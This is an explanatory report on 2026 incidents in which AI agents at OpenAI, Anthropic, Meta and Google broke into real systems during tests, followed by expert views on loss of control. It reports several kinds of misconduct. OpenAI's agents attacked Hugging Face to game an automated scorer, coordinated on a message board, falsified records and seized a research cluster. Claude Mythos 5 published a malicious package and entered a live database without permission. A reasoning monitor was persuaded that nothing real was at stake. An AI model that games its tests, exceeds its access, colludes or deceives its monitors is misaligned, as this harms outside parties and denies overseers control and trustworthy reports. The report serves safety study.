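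The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no known solution. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. It made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

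The agents' cooperation is some of the most informative evidence from the incident. Goldstein suggested that weaker systems could become dangerous by acting together, and in this case hundreds of agents divided up the work, handed out assignments and agreed on signals for when to wait. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also argued and got in one another's way. Some refused on ethical grounds to take part, but more than 90 per cent of the agents on the board when the attack sped up soon joined it.

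Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own task, or ended their own run, to gain information for the other agents. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. However, ending one run doesn't delete the model, so the agents may have had little to lose.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. In a summary of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) reports deliberate falsification in more than 7 per cent of the records examined, all of it in small tests that were easy to notice. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. That is only partly reassuring, because people would rely on the same records to find out what had happened.

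OpenAI was slow to recognize the problem. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant. The agents set up a new board on July 8, and an alert exposed the whole incident on July 19. By then, agents also had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have triggered an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

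Wijk and colleagues took no payment for their independent inquiry, but they spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They looked mainly at the period from July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. In each, Anthropic had asked a model to find secret information on a fictional company's computer and told the model it had no internet access. However, the test environment was misconfigured and the model was online.

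Anthropic is most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then entered a security company's live database with a password that one of those systems had leaked. It mostly maintained throughout that its environment was simulated.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models seemed to treat their environment as a simulation. It revised that view after further tests. When it showed the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 one piece at a time, they classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as real. In another test, Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in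 which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it was no less likely to go ahead. It abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. The model's earlier steps also seemed to make it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier.

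The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that it was allowed to attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real. This may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

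In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to say what they would do in a real environment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that a wrongly configured test doesn't explain. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

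Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a configuration error had again put the model online, whereas OpenAI's agents had gained internet access on their own. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like those in the earlier cases. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, a firm involved in the testing, denied that the model had escaped its test environment or done anything sophisticated. Google later confirmed that its Gemini models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

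### Reckless pursuit of a task, or a bid for power?

None of these incidents was a loss of control under the 2026 definition, because the developers could stop the runs without ruinous losses. They are better evidence about two premises in the argument for conflict. The agents made long plans and carried them out over hours or days, which fits the first premise. They also sought access and passwords because these were useful, which fits the third. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered whatever might help the group.

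The incidents offer little support for the second premise, that an AI has goals reaching far into the future. In everything the investigators found, the AIs were trying to pass a test. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to escape oversight in its four cases. A patient AI that was hiding its ambitions might behave the same way. But the OpenAI agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, which would be odd for an AI hiding its goals.

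An AI can do serious damage without a long-term goal. A model that will attack a stranger's database to finish an exercise might also resist an operator who tries to interrupt it. Unlike an AI with a long-term goal, it would normally have no reason to resist once the task ended, and it would have no use for permanent control over anyone.

In these tests, the developers had asked the models to hack something and had removed safeguards that protect the public versions. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe as its four. But most of those records probably come from models that had no chance to reach the internet,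 so the search is weak evidence of what they would have done with access.

Anthropic was also judging its own models. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to staff and confidential records. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies.

### How the picture changed during 2026

In the February safety report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also warned that testing before release had become less reliable, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

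Anthropic's pre-release checks found no misalignment as serious as that of Mythos 5, partly because Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A model that is good at recognising tests can still mistake reality for a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it treated the real internet as a simulation. A developer who tells a model that a test is harmless may therefore make it more dangerous if the test turns out to have real effects.

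By July, the Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors, described AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing. In it, Bengio and colleagues also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may leave people unable to check the oversight. Anthropic soon provided an example. One of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Another new Anthropic system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, did catch such behaviour reliably.

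The February judgement about abilities is harder to assess. In August, OpenAI wrote that the abilities of current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Its agents had shown that they could find unknown security flaws, spread across several organisations' computers and organise themselves in large numbers, but not that they could survive a determined attempt to remove them. They ran on OpenAI's servers at OpenAI's expense, and the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing. The weak point was detection, which took eleven days from the creation of the second message board.

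The judgement that AI can't yet cause a lasting loss of control may still be right, but it now depends more on how quickly developers notice trouble and less on their models' limits.

### What experts believe

People close to the evidence disagree about how alarming it is. In Irregular's account, the Meta case sounds like a fault in a test. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last, and admits being surprised by it.

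Surveys cover more people but are less informative about the current evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer was 5 per cent among those asked how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It was 10 per cent among others, who were asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome.

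These answers can't both be right, because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The narrower question probably drew the higher number because it named a vivid cause. Since the estimate doubles with the wording of the question, we can't use it to tell whether the risk is 5 or 10 per cent, but it does show that many researchers don't consider the risk negligible.

There are other reasons not to rely on such figures. Most of the invited researchers didn't respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting how societies will handle them. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody has a record of predicting losses of control over AI. The survey was also conducted before every incident described here. Even one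 careful person's estimate can change a lot, as Carlsmith's did in little more than a year.

Better incident records would give experts more evidence for their estimates. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The investigators would try to find out what drove a model's behaviour and how its training and the conditions of its use produced that motive.
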